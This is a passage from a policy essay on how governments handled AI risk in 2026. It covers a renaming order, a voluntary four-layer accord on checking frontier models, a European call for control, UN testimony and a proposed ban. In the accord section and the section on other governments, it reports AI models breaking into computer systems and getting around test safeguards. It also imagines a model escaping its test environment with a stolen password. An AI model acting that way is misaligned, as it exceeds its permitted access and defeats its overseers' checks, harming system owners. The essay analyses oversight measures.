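In a January 2026 memorandum subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", the Department of War (2026) described the change that AI was bringing to warfare as "a race". It aimed to build on America's lead over its adversaries and make American soldiers "more lethal and efficient". In June, the Executive Office of the President's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provided for classified tests of what AI models can do. Such tests could reveal a model that was hard to control, but if officials keep the results secret, researchers elsewhere will not learn from them.

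The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* in August 2026. Congress had required such a strategy in the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. The strategy lists "AI and autonomy", submarine warfare and space as the three priority areas for battlefield dominance. It directs government agencies to prioritise these technologies in national security research.

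The drafters' overview of the dangers lists four geopolitical trends, all beginning with the words "Potential adversaries", who invest, seek advantages, disrupt supply chains and steal. The drafters also warned that excessive regulation might hold American industry back, and acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies would mean for national security, and when. But the overview includes no danger that could start in an American laboratory without a foreign government's help.

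They noted that military technology was shortening the time available for decisions, and gave this as a reason for the United States to "move decisively" to keep its advantage. In 2016, by contrast, Stephen Smith had responded to the same trend by suggesting limits on speed.

### What the president means by "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had asked his followers on social media to choose between two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 per cent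 of more than 50,000 votes.

The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so it does not set a new standard of ability. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. A spam filter qualifies, because someone has given it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox and it decides which messages to block.

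Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability far above people's in nearly all cognitive tasks, which AlphaGo did not reach and a spam filter never will. He asked what might happen if a machine crossed that threshold. Trump used the word for AI as a whole, good or bad, old or new, and to praise machines that already exist.

American officials now have the same trouble with "superintelligence" that JASON had with the two meanings of "autonomy". Readers of an agency paper on the risks of super intelligence would not be able to tell from its title whether it was about biased hiring software or human extinction. Counting how often federal documents use the term after September 2026 would therefore not show how concerned officials are.

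Existing laws keep their wording, so Section 1535 still refers to artificial intelligence and AGI. But the steering committee may have to call the subject super intelligence in its report to Congress, because the report is a new executive-branch document. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress. A definition that sets a threshold could remove much of the confusion.

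### Four layers of checking

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the same day, deals with control more directly than its name suggests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable ones at any time:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether their aims match its own, during training as well as after release.
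2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outsider assesses the controls.
4. Independent members of the company's board receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four such break-ins by its Claude models, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

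Suppose a model in training escapes its test environment and uses a stolen password. Under the accord, the company's monitoring should catch it, the internal team should already have tested whether the monitoring could, and the outside assessor should have noticed if both the monitoring and the internal testing were inadequate. The accord comes closer to addressing Bostrom's problem than Section 1535 does, because it covers a company's systems before anyone has bought or deployed them.

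The accord's weakness is that companies check themselves. None of the four layers is a government body, and the accord creates no legal duty. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Such dismissals matter because a board committee can act only on warnings that reach it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text leaves open whether the measures could later become law, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

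### Other governments and a proposed ban

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, warned of "serious risks to safety and security". It cited AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call, which sought compulsory testing of frontier models and possibly an international body to oversee them. The Dutch government was now asking for international control, nine years after the Hague Centre had suggested that smaller defence forces explore the subject. Neither Finland nor the Netherlands had a leading AI company, so they could not impose the tests alone.

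The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help them comply includes loss of control among those risks. But the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry could run a system under weaker rules than a company selling the same technology to the public.

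Two days after the leaders' call, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that frontier AI poses three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He wanted a shared system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and developing ways for states to verify one another's claims.

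The American government would not go that far. Kratsios told the same meeting that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation, according to Wiley. He pointed instead to American work on cybersecurity and testing models. The disagreement was mainly about who should do the checking, since the accord Trump announced six days later also calls for outside evaluation.

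In Congress that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter approach, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, describes the bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill uses "superintelligence" for a dangerous kind of system, as Bostrom did, while the president uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

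The list of precursors is necessary but hard to get right. A ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late, since the authorities might be unable to enforce it against a machine more capable than they are. But if the list includes abilities that current models already have, the law would forbid products that millions of people use, as Reason has complained. David Abecassis faced the same choice when he suggested drawing the line for deterrence at advanced chips and huge data centres. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

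An American ban would also apply only to Americans. It would remove the danger from laboratories in the United States, where the leading companies work, but a rival could carry on, and the sponsors would still need the kind of verified agreement that Kratsios resisted. The bill has not become law. These are the main documents since 2017:

| Document | Year | Existential risk or loss of control | Requirements |
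|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Centre for Strategic Studies report | 2017 | Superintelligence could bring unprecedented risks and opportunities | None; recommends exploring them |
| National Security Commission on AI, final report | 2021 | Concentrates on reliability and rivals | None; recommends more spending and human authority over nuclear weapons |
| Center for AI Safety statement | 2023 | Extinction risk deserves priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | None |
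| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Harm could be catastrophic, including from problems of control | Nothing binding; further cooperation and summits |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission report | 2024 | Absent from its recommendation on AGI | None; recommends a state-funded race to AGI |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2024–25 | The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks; military systems are exempt |
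| Section 1535 | 2025 | No mention of extinction; covers human override of military AI | A Pentagon committee, quarterly meetings and a report by 31 January 2027 |
| National Security Science and Technology Strategy | 2026 | Absent from its overview of dangers | Agencies should give priority to military AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 2026 | Serious risks from systems that evade safeguards | Nothing binding; seeks compulsory testing |
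| Executive Order 14434 | 2026 | Renames AI without changing policy on its risks | Agencies must use "super intelligence"; science adviser must propose a definition |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 2026 | Covers models' aims and unintended hacking | Four layers of checks, all voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 2026 (not law) | Treats superintelligence itself as the danger | Would ban it and its precursors, and pause advanced development |
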